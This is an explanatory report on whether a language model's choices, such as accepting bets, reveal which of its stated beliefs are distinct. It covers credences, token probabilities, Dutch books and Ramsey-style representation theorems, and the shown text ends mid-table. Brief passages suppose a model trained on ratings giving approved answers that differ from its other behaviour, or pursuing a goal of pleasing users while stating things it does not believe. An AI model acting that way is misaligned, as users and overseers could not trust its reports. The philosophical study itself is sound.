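# Can an AI System's Behaviour Show Which of Its Stated Beliefs Are Distinct?

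## The question and the ideas it needs

Individuating beliefs means determining when two beliefs are the same and when they are different. Philosophers have long argued over how to do this for people, and the problem now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs will make statements on almost any subject, and their statements are often inconsistent. Two statements may express different beliefs, the same belief in different words, or no belief at all. One old proposal is to look at what the system would choose, including which bets it would take, instead of comparing its sentences.

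Suppose somebody talks to a language model about tomorrow's weather in three separate conversations. In the first, the model puts the chance of rain at 70%. In the second, it puts the chance of a dry day, meaning a day with no rain at all, at 45%. In the third, the person offers the model a bet in which it gains a dollar if it rains and loses a dollar if it doesn't, and the model refuses.

The two percentages add up to 115, but they should add up to 100. A 45% chance of a dry day leaves 55% for rain, so the model has in effect given two figures for rain, 70% and 55%. Its refusal of the bet fits neither figure, because the bet is worth 40 cents on average at 70% (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1) and 10 cents at 55%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports substantial incoherence in real models' forecasts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026)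 discusses a case similar to the rain example, in which a model gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds.

One interpretation is that the model has a single belief and reports it inaccurately. Perhaps its real confidence in rain is 60%, and the two answers are off by ten points and by five. The refusal then needs a separate explanation, such as a strong dislike of losing money. Smolin and Wilder make a similar assumption. They treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each output reflects noisily, and they check whether one number can predict a model's responses to 16 prompts about the same case. One number predicts the responses well for the most capable of their nine models, which ranged from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

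Another interpretation is that the model has two beliefs. One state produces its answers to questions about rain, another produces its answers to questions about dry days, and nothing makes the two consistent. People can be inconsistent in this way too, as when someone plans a picnic for Saturday but tells a neighbour not to hang out the washing that day. But this still doesn't explain the refusal, since both beliefs are reasons to take the bet.

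Or the system may have no belief about rain, and "70%" might just be the sort of answer that tends to follow a question about it. In an essay on what he calls "LLM psychology", Bryan Wilder describes the extreme case, a completely disordered agent whose responses in one situation give no information about its responses in any other. He thinks one can't really describe that agent as having beliefs.

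Three outputs are too few to show which of these verdicts is right. Suppose the person repeats the exercise for a hundred different days. If there is one belief, the rain figure, the dry-day figure and the willingness to bet should all change together as the weather outlook changes. If there are two, the rain answers should change together, and so should the dry-day answers, but the two groups should not track each other. If there are none, knowing some of the answers would not help the person guess the rest.

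### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a system has beliefs is a separate question from what it believes. Keeling and Street (2024) treat the two questions separately in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They find it plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of belief, and argue that even if models do, the usual ways of measuring those degrees may give false results.

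The existence question tends to crowd out all the others. Jessica Hullman satirises this in her dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026). A speaker tries to present a study of how language models make medical decisions, but the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker switches to "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and runs out of time before anyone asks what the probabilities were.

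This report is about a third question: when are two of a system's beliefs distinct? We can work on it without first settling whether AI systems have beliefs at all. Someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction still has to decide whether the fiction should contain one belief about tomorrow's rain or two. The two questions overlap in one place, because one possible verdict is that the system has no belief about tomorrow's rain. But a system could lack that belief and still have many about other things.

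### The basic terms

A *disposition* is what a thing would do if certain conditions held, whether or not they ever do. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass disposed to shatter when struck. This definition is a little too simple, because the conditions that test a disposition can also remove it. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the plain "it would do this if that happened" analysis false and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. A glass that hardened at the instant of any blow, for example, would be fragile beforehand but never break. This matters for language models because the question that tests a disposition also becomes part of the text from which the model produces its answer. A *choice disposition* is a disposition to pick one option over others, such as accepting a bet rather than refusing it.

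A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay no more than 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise.

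Credences lead to action only in combination with what the agent wants. *Utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers someone's utility by 1, whether or not it rains, and getting soaked lowers it by 5. Carrying the umbrella is then the better choice whenever their credence in rain is above 0.2, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Someone who likes getting wet would leave it at home whatever their credence in rain.

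Utility also makes the refused bet hard to interpret. If the model's credence in rain is 0.7, refusing makes sense if a lost dollar matters more than 2.33 times as much as a gained one (0.7 ÷ 0.3). If its credence is 0.55, a lost dollar only has to matter more than 1.22 times as much. So the refusal might be evidence about what the model believes or about what it values.

A *proposition* is what somebody believes. It is commonly modelled as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. "It will rain tomorrow" and "Tomorrow will not be dry" are true in exactly the same worlds, so on this model they express one proposition, just as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. This depends on what "dry" means. If a dry day were one with less than a millimetre of rain, drizzly worlds would count as both rainy and dry, and a 15% credence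 in drizzle would make the answers of 70% for rain and 45% for a dry day consistent.

A set of beliefs has *logical closure* if it includes everything that follows from it. People's beliefs do not have this property. In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) describes Mandy, a criminology student who guesses that Michigan had around 150 murders last year. When someone mentions Detroit, she remembers that the city alone had more than 200. She already had this information when she guessed, but hadn't drawn the consequence for Michigan. The example is based on a real experiment in which one group of Arizona students gave a median guess of 200 murders for Detroit, and another gave a median of 100 for all of Michigan.

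*Logical omniscience* is closure together with certainty of every logical and mathematical truth. A logically omniscient person would not need a calculator and would know how to solve a Rubik's cube on sight, because the coloured faces show all the information needed.

### How to question a language model

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The *prompt* is the text someone sends the model. The *context window* is all the text the model can draw on while producing an answer, including the answer so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory, separate from the large body of text used in training. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token by *sampling*, a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

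The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. How much they vary depends on a setting called the *temperature*. If the model computes a score $x_k$ for token $k$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose the prompt asks whether it will rain tomorrow, and at $T = 1$ the token "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "No" has 0.30. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.84, and at $T = 2$ it drops to 0.60, though the model hasn't changed. Keeling and Street conclude that one can't infer a credence from how often an answer appears unless the temperature stays at its training value, typically 1, and sampling covers all the tokens. Even then, they think, nobody has explained why those frequencies should track a credence.

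The 70% in the rain case is a probability that the model *wrote out*. It is a piece of text and came out of the same lottery as any other text. A probability *read from the token probabilities* is a different thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both. For the written kind, the prompt asks for the probability that the model's guess is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and nothing else. For the other kind, the prompt asks whether an answer is true or false, and the researchers look at the probabilities of those two words as the first token of the response:

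$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.56 and "False" has 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. The researchers calculate this number, which the model never writes.

Confidence can be measured in many ways. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and this average seems to depend on how predictable the wording is as well as on how likely the event is. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four signals: token probabilities, the frequency of an answer over many samples, a written percentage, and hedges in ordinary words. Researchers don't agree on which signal is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that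 the best signal can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. Keeling and Street also raise the more basic worry that a token is not a proposition, so a probability of 0.7 on "Yes" is primarily a fact about which word comes next.

It also matters whose beliefs these would be. An *instance* is a model together with one particular text in its context window. The three rain conversations share a model but not a context window, so they involve three instances. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates for the mind in a language model, if there is one. These include the model itself, the hardware, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the personas that it takes on. They think the single-conversation view and two persona-based views have the strongest case. If each conversation has its own believer, the rain case is much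 like an ordinary disagreement among three people.

Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence of how much instances differ. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then drew several probability reports from each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reports depended on which stretch of reasoning came before, though responses from one stretch still helped predict responses from another. Putting all the rain questions into one conversation would not solve the problem, because the 70% would already be in the context window when the model was asked about a dry day, and the model might write 30% simply to match.

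### The criterion

The proposal being tested is that two stated beliefs are distinct only if holding one without the other would change what the system is disposed to do in some possible situation.

The situation only has to be possible. In the umbrella example, credences of 0.55 and 0.70 in rain lead to the same choice, since both are well above the threshold of 0.2. If the umbrella were so heavy that carrying it meant losing 3 units, the threshold would rise to 0.6, and only the person with the higher credence would carry it. So the two credences pass the test even if no such umbrella exists.

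The idea behind the criterion draws heavily on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who in 1984 described belief and desire as "correlative dispositional states" (quoted in Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality*). On this account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. A belief only has to separate some possibilities from others to play this role, and Stalnaker inferred that beliefs which separate them in the same way have the same content. Hoek states a principle in a similar spirit, the "(Quacks-Like-a-)Duck Principle", on which an agent has a belief if it has the behavioural dispositions that go with that belief and has them because of its beliefs.

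Stalnaker's inference implies that the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 and the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1 are the same belief, because mathematical truths are true in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this absurd, and most people would agree. It is less obvious whether the criterion itself has the same result, since that depends on what counts as doing something.

If writing a sentence counts as behaviour, the criterion is very easy to satisfy. A student who writes the right answer to the sum and the wrong one for the cosine has done two different things. The criterion is much stricter if only choices between outcomes count, and many statements that look different may then turn out to express the same belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes some theories that go beyond outward behaviour and include dispositions to have further mental states or conscious experiences,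 which no record of choices would show directly. The line between writing a sentence and making a choice is especially hard to draw for language models, because a model in a conversation accepts a bet by writing that it accepts.

The answer also depends on how one describes the situations. Hoek treats an option as a function that assigns a utility to each possible world. By that definition, a bet on rain and a bet against a dry day, both at even odds, are the same option, since each gains a dollar in every rainy world and loses a dollar in every dry one. Suppose the model reliably refuses the first bet and reliably accepts the second. The same choices can be described in two ways. If we describe the offers by their payoffs, the model does two incompatible things in one situation, which looks like an error. If we describe them by their wording, the model has a stable disposition in each of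 two situations, which is some reason to count two beliefs.

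## Why behaviour is proposed as the test of belief

The criterion makes sense only if what a system would do determines what it believes. Several philosophers have defended this view of belief, though they disagree about how much counts as behaviour.

### Belief and desire as a pair

In his book *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. Believers are disposed to do what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. Someone wants a thing if they are disposed to do whatever would tend to produce it, supposing their beliefs are true. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model could represent the world in great detail and still have no beliefs in this sense, if nothing in its behaviour amounted to pursuing a goal.

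Each half of the definition mentions the other, and for good reason. Suppose an agent may take one of two free tickets. One pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and the other pays a dollar if it doesn't. If the agent's credence in rain is $p$ and a dollar has utility $u$, the rain ticket is better by

$$pu - (1-p)u = (2p-1)u$$

Two agents can disagree about the weather and still make the same choice. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain who values the dollar at 1 gets 0.4 and takes the rain ticket. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in rain who would hate to have the dollar, and values it at −1, also takes the rain ticket, because (−0.4) × (−1) is also 0.4.

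Offering each of them a dollar would tell them apart, since only one would accept it. But that test assumes that both agents believe the thing on offer is a dollar, and any other test would also have to assume some further belief or desire. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, accepts that we can only attribute beliefs and desires together, but doesn't think this is a problem because we normally assume a rich background of other attitudes. It is easy to assume that a person wants a dollar, since nearly everyone likes money, but much less clear why a chatbot would want one.

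### Thoughts and feelings as well as actions

Stalnaker's definition mentions only action. Eric Schwitzgebel gives a broader account in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, using the example of the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with this belief has *behavioural* dispositions, such as refusing to wear them. They have *cognitive* dispositions, or dispositions to enter further mental states, such as a lower opinion of a friend who wears them. They also have *phenomenal* dispositions, or dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as revulsion. No finite list covers all of these dispositions. For example, a person who wanted to put off a suitor might wear plaid dungarees because they believe them hideous.

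Schwitzgebel holds that anyone who has enough of this pattern, across a wide enough range of situations, has the belief. "There's nothing more to it", he writes, and the believer doesn't need a particular kind of brain, or any brain. He compares beliefs to personality traits, since being an extravert is just being disposed to act, think and feel the way extraverts do.

Sometimes only part of the pattern is present. If a paralysed person has the right thoughts and feelings but can't act, Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say they have the belief, because the paralysis excuses the missing behaviour. If someone feels passionately sure of something but, for no reason, never says it or acts on it, he expects us to have no clear intuition about whether they believe it. A system that behaves correctly but has no experiences is at best an in-between case. He also calls counting someone's stored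 beliefs a "pseudopuzzle", which arises from picturing beliefs as items in a warehouse. His account therefore supports using dispositions to identify beliefs, but it also suggests that the question of whether someone has one belief or two may sometimes have no exact answer.

Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, so Schwitzgebel proposes a substitute for belief, called *belief\**, whose definition leaves out experience. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably says so when asked, brings it up when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter. It must also keep doing this unless it gets evidence to the contrary.

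In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time probably had no belief\* on such matters, though their answers about Paris were consistent enough. Models have improved a lot since then. Smolin and Wilder think talking about beliefs wasn't necessarily useful for early models but is for highly capable ones.

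### Beliefs as good explanations

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out together what the speaker means and what the speaker believes. He held that there is nothing to learn about the speaker's beliefs beyond what a fully informed interpreter could learn. David Lewis set a similar problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), where the interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a person. Lewis supports interpretationism only in part, though, since Frankish lists an earlier paper of his among the theories that treat beliefs as internal states.

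In Daniel Dennett's version, we take the *intentional stance* towards a system when we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act rationally. If this yields good predictions that we couldn't feasibly get from the system's physics or design, he holds that the system really is a believer.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a hypothesis that explains well should make accurate predictions, make them in a wide range of circumstances, and make them easy to derive. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second test, because we have no independent way to say when an apple wants this. Treating ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than treating it as something with beliefs, even though it might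 fool somebody for an hour.

Attributing beliefs to a modern language model can help predict its answers. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, it might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of the model's training data and billions of internal weights could be correct, but nobody could use it to predict that answer. Assuming that the model believes Lu is a French history professor lets us predict much the same answer with almost no effort. This assumption can fit even when the model invents facts. For example, a model that makes up a job at Harvard for Lu might then give Lu an office in Cambridge. But if a model's answers were wildly inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs, as Wilder does for his completely disordered agent.

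The same tests apply to the rain example. Two separate beliefs about rain make a more complex hypothesis than one, so an interpretationist should accept them only if they improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity.

### The argument for the criterion

These theories suggest an argument with three premises:

1. A system's pattern of dispositions fixes what it believes.
2. Two beliefs with the same pattern play the same role in explaining what the system does.
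3. Nothing apart from that role distinguishes one belief from another.

If all three are true, two beliefs with the same pattern are one belief, and beliefs are distinct only if some possible situation would lead to different behaviour.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, doubt that dispositions *fix* belief but agree that they are good evidence of it. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, but holding the knife isn't what makes him one. If behaviour is only evidence of belief, two different beliefs could in principle produce identical behaviour, and the criterion would be a useful rule with exceptions. Philosophers who think that a belief requires a particular kind of inner representation would also reject the premise that dispositions fix belief.

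Researchers who can look inside a system still need to study its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent in this sense. Researchers often look for beliefs with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activity, but Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are fine-grained enough to separate belief from acceptance. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence, so researchers must change both and observe what the system does to find out which one it has. This is a good reason to require behavioural evidence, but it doesn't show that belief is only behaviour.

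The premise about sameness of role runs into the package problem. A delivery robot that can't talk might believe that Elm Street is closed until Friday for roadworks, or that it is closed until Friday for a street fair. If the robot only wants to deliver parcels, it takes the same detour either way. If it also wanted to sell ice cream, it would go to different places depending on which it believed. "The same pattern" therefore has to mean the same pattern under any desires and background beliefs the system *could* have, which is a lot more than anyone can observe. Varying these is easier with a language model than with a person, because a line in the prompt can give the model a new goal.

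The claim that nothing besides behaviour distinguishes beliefs has the least independent support. One argument for it uses Dennett's principle of parsimony, which, as Frankish presents it, says that we shouldn't attribute a more specific belief than our predictions require. We can treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something in a certain state, but we shouldn't say it believes that the *room* is too *hot*, because it can't tell rooms and temperatures from other things. By the same reasoning, if "it will rain" and "it won't be dry" lead to the same predictions in every case, there is no point in attributing two beliefs.

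But parsimony is a guide for people who want predictions, and a distinction can be real even if it doesn't help predict anything. Frankish allows that interpreters with different interests may use different models of belief, some covering only actions and others including thoughts and feelings, and that each may pick out a real pattern. Two interpreters could then count a system's beliefs differently without either being wrong. Anyone who accepts Schwitzgebel's phenomenal dispositions would also have to include what a system would feel in the criterion, since two beliefs might differ only in that.

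The criterion does handle one familiar objection. Frankish points out that a person can think Picasso was Spanish and yet not think this of whoever painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, although Picasso painted it and both beliefs would concern the same fact. These seem to be two beliefs, and they count as two under the criterion, because someone who has only the first may leave that painting out of the Spanish pile when sorting paintings by the artist's nationality.

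### Why choice might count for more than speech

Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so this argument gives no reason to prefer bets to sentences as a test of belief. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* in a chatbot are almost entirely about the text it writes.

The case for giving choices more weight is that what a believer says can easily differ from everything else they do. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically, so the sentences don't express any of the person's many beliefs. A less extreme mismatch could arise in a chatbot. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, so a model might learn to give the approved answer to a direct question while the rest of its behaviour stayed the same. Choices can also have stakes that statements lack. Someone who only says there is a 70% chance of rain loses nothing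 if the day is dry, but someone who has bet on rain loses money, and so has a reason to think about how confident they really are.

One objection is that a chatbot's choices are also text. The same network writes "70%" and "I accept the bet", and developers could train it on bets as easily as on answers. It also loses nothing when the money in a hypothetical bet goes to someone else. Frankish argues that language models perform only one type of intentional action. If he is right, reporting a probability and accepting a bet are both actions of that type, and it's hard to see why one would reveal more about the model's beliefs than the other.

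Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. On this view, a model that outputs "70%" when asked the chance of rain hasn't said anything about rain, and a model that outputs "I accept" when offered a bet hasn't accepted it. The argument therefore gives no reason to trust a model's choices over its statements.

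Goldstein and Levinstein think it is possible to act through text. People resign, buy shares and end relationships by typing, and a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with early versions of ChatGPT. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. GPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer. This is some evidence that choices made in text can be sensibly related, although the models are now old.

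A more useful distinction is between *reporting* a belief and *using* it. A model reports a belief when asked for the chance of rain. If it is asked to plan tomorrow's garden party, whether the plan includes a marquee shows whether it uses that belief. Both responses are text, but training that changes one answer is unlikely to change every plan, estimate and recommendation that depends on it, so a large and varied set of uses is harder to distort than a single report. This seems a better reason to prefer choices than the claim that a model has something to lose by choosing badly. It also means that one bet on rain is hardly better evidence than one statement about it.

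### Systems that act through tools

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) thinks it is misleading to talk about the beliefs of a bare language model, which only computes probabilities for the next token. He thinks such talk becomes more appropriate as people build the model into systems that do more.

When a system can run programs or control a robot, the text it produces has effects whether or not anyone reads it. Suppose a coding agent reports that a bug is in the login code, then spends an hour editing the payment code. Its actions don't match its report, and the software will work or fail regardless of what the agent reported. Schwitzgebel describes a nursing robot that keeps a patient's pills in a particular drawer. If someone secretly moves the pills and the robot goes to the old drawer, a natural explanation is that the robot believes they are still there.

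Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of coding agents hard to dismiss. These agents split a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user's prompt, which Goldstein and Levinstein treat as a complication for the view that the agents have desires of their own. A known goal makes it easier to work out an agent's *beliefs*, because it supplies the desire in Stalnaker's pair of belief and desire. If the agent wants the tests to pass, the file it edits is evidence of where it thinks the bug is. This advantage is limited because training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence the agent, and it is not clear which takes priority.

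Another complication they raise is that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, though this isn't true of every agent. *AI Wellbeing* discusses agents built on GPT-3.5 that lived in a simulated town called Smallville and kept a running file of their observations and plans in English. One of them had the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do.

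*AI Wellbeing* treats a sentence in such a file as the best candidate for a belief, so someone might count beliefs by counting sentences. Suppose a file contains both "It will rain tomorrow" and "Tomorrow will not be dry". Applying the criterion would mean deleting one of them and checking whether the agent would ever act differently. It might, because the Smallville agents use the language model to pick relevant memories, and the wording could affect which ones it picks. If the deletion could never change the agent's behaviour, the two sentences would express one belief.

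### The published cases for AI belief

Cappelen and Dever are the most confident that AI systems have beliefs. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They add that answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals, so they conclude that language models are full cognitive agents. They don't count mistakes as evidence against this, because children make things up and refuse to answer questions too, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

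*Are language models rational?* (2024) challenges the step from knowledge to belief, because a state can carry information without being a belief. Even in humans, many representations are not beliefs. Someone who imagines rain, for example, need not believe it is wet outside. Cappelen and Dever reply that if a model's correct answers don't come from knowledge, its continued success looks like an unexplained fluke. This is a reasonable argument that the model believes *something*, but it doesn't show how many beliefs the model has. A model that can name both the capital of Spain and the country whose capital is Madrid might have one belief or two.

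Lederman and Mahowald challenge the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. They think this view can explain a lot of new text, but has trouble explaining new names. When they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a name for them, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that *if* interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They make no claim about consciousness, and note that many theories also attribute beliefs to spiders and fish.

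Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act. They consider the most serious threat to be that a small change in a prompt's wording can completely change a model's behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or there might be one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that often says things it doesn't believe. In the rain example, there would be three believers who disagree under the first reply, while under the second there could be a single believer whose reports are unreliable. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how models' behaviour holds up across many different prompts, and the same evidence would be needed to decide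 how many believers there are.

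## How choices reveal degrees of belief, and what they leave open

In the example of the two free tickets, someone who expected rain and liked money made the same choice as someone who expected a dry day and hated money, so one choice couldn't tell them apart. A large set of choices can reveal much more, and in the twentieth century Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage each worked out a way to get exact credences from such a set.

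The link between credences and choices is *expected utility*. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might produce, where each state of the world counts in proportion to the agent's credence in it:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the agent's credence in state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of choosing $a$ if $s$ is the actual state. The rule is to pick the option with the highest total, as in the umbrella example.

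### Running the rule backwards

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". His way of measuring it starts from preferences alone. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that he first looks for a proposition that the agent thinks is as likely to be true as false and that is *ethically neutral*, meaning that its truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself.

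Suppose Maya would rather have a bicycle than a watch, and doesn't care for its own sake how a coin lands. We let her choose between two bets. One gives her the bicycle on heads and the watch on tails, and the other does the reverse. If she is indifferent between the bets, her credence in heads must be 0.5, because otherwise she would prefer the one that gives her the bicycle on the more likely side.

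We can now use the coin to measure Maya's utilities. Let the bicycle have a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0. If Maya is indifferent between the watch and a coin toss between the bicycle and no prize, the watch has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between a radio and a coin toss between the bicycle and the watch, the radio has a utility of 0.75. With more tosses like these, we can divide the scale as finely as we like.

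Finally, we offer her the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If she values this offer exactly as much as the radio, her credence in rain is 0.75. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, calls the general version the betting formula:

$$P(\text{rain}) = \frac{U(\text{bet}) - U(\text{lose})}{U(\text{win}) - U(\text{lose})}$$

The last step assumes that a bicycle is worth as much to Maya on a wet day as on a dry one. This assumption will be very important below.

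De Finetti's more direct method (1937) takes someone's credence in rain to be the price, in dollars, at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. This avoids having to measure utilities, but it assumes that utility increases proportionally with money, which is roughly true for small sums and clearly false for large ones.

Savage (1954) started from comparisons. If Maya would rather win a prize if it rains than win it if a red ball is drawn from an urn, she thinks rain is more likely. Suppose the urn has 100 balls, and she prefers to bet on rain when 69 are red but on the urn when 71 are red. Her credence in rain is then between 0.69 and 0.71. An urn with more balls gives a narrower range.

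### The Dutch book

De Finetti's prices also supply an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose the language model that put rain at 70% and a dry day at 45% would trade at those prices. A bookmaker sells it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 70 cents, and another that pays $1 if the day is dry, for 45 cents. The model pays $1.15 and gets back $1, because exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 15 cents whatever the weather. If its figures had been 60% and 30%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for 90 cents and collected $1, leaving the model with a 10-cent loss.

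De Finetti proved that if an agent's prices for a finite list of events fit a probability function, no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. If they don't fit one, the agent is incoherent and some combination does guarantee a loss. The first result holds because each bet is worth zero on average by the agent's own credences. Any combination of the bets therefore also averages zero, so it can't lose in every state.

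The size of the guaranteed loss measures how incoherent the prices are. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) defines it as the largest profit that a bookmaker can be sure of when the stakes add up to one dollar. In the rain case, the bookmaker puts half a ticket on each side and is sure of 7.5 cents. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a known result that this loss equals the smallest adjustment that would make the prices coherent, measured by the largest change in any one price. Lowering both of the model's figures by 7.5 points gives 62.5% and 37.5%, which add up to 100%.

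This Dutch book comes from the model's statements, but the model also refused to risk a dollar on rain at even odds. That is the same as refusing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, so a bookmaker is unlikely to sell it that ticket for 70 cents. The model might therefore never lose any money, even though its *stated* credences are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar likewise computed their Dutch books from models' forecasts.

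The argument also assumes a single agent. A bookmaker could take the same 15 cents from two friends who each named one of the prices, even though neither friend is inconsistent. So a Dutch book that uses prices from separate conversations doesn't show that any one believer is inconsistent.

Dragonevskiy shows how a language model could get into this position by doing its training task perfectly. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and writes formally 70% of the time, and half from an author who denies it and writes informally 70% of the time. A perfect predictor would affirm the claim with probability 0.7 in a formal conversation and 0.3 in an informal one, so a bookmaker could buy a $1 bet on the claim from it at 30 cents and sell it back at 70. Both probabilities correctly predict the text, but style is evidence only about who is writing, so a user's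 informal writing gives the model no evidence about whether the claim is true.

### What a representation theorem proves

Savage turned his method into a *representation theorem*. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the typical form. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, then exactly one probability function and one utility function together produce those preferences by the expected-utility rule. (The zero and the unit of the utility scale are a free choice, as they are for temperature.)

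Some of the constraints are meant to be requirements of rationality. One is that preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. Another is that if two options have the same result in some state, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them.

People break this second constraint in a puzzle due to Maurice Allais. Many would take a million dollars for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. The two pairs differ only by an 89% chance of a million, which both options in the first pair include, so no utility function fits both choices.

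Uniqueness also depends on other constraints that have little to do with rationality. Elliott says theorists generally regard these as the least plausible part of any such theorem. Savage had to assume that the agent has preferences over *every* way of assigning outcomes to states, including, in the umbrella example, an option that leaves someone soaked on a dry day. He also had to assume infinitely many states, so that the urn can be as big as the measurement requires. Real agents have far fewer preferences than this, so several sets of credences may fit those preferences equally well.

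### When utility depends on the state

The uniqueness claim has a bigger gap, which remains even if an agent has all the preferences Savage requires. His theorem gives a unique set of credences only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the same preferences fit almost any set of credences.

Ann has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and a dollar is worth 4 to her in any weather. Beth has a credence of 0.8 in rain. She likes to spend her money outdoors, so a dollar is worth 4 to her on a dry day and only 1 on a wet one. For small sums, the expected utilities are:

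| Offer | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar if it rains | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| A dollar if it is dry | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 60 cents in any weather | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Three dollars if it rains | 6.0 | 2.4 |

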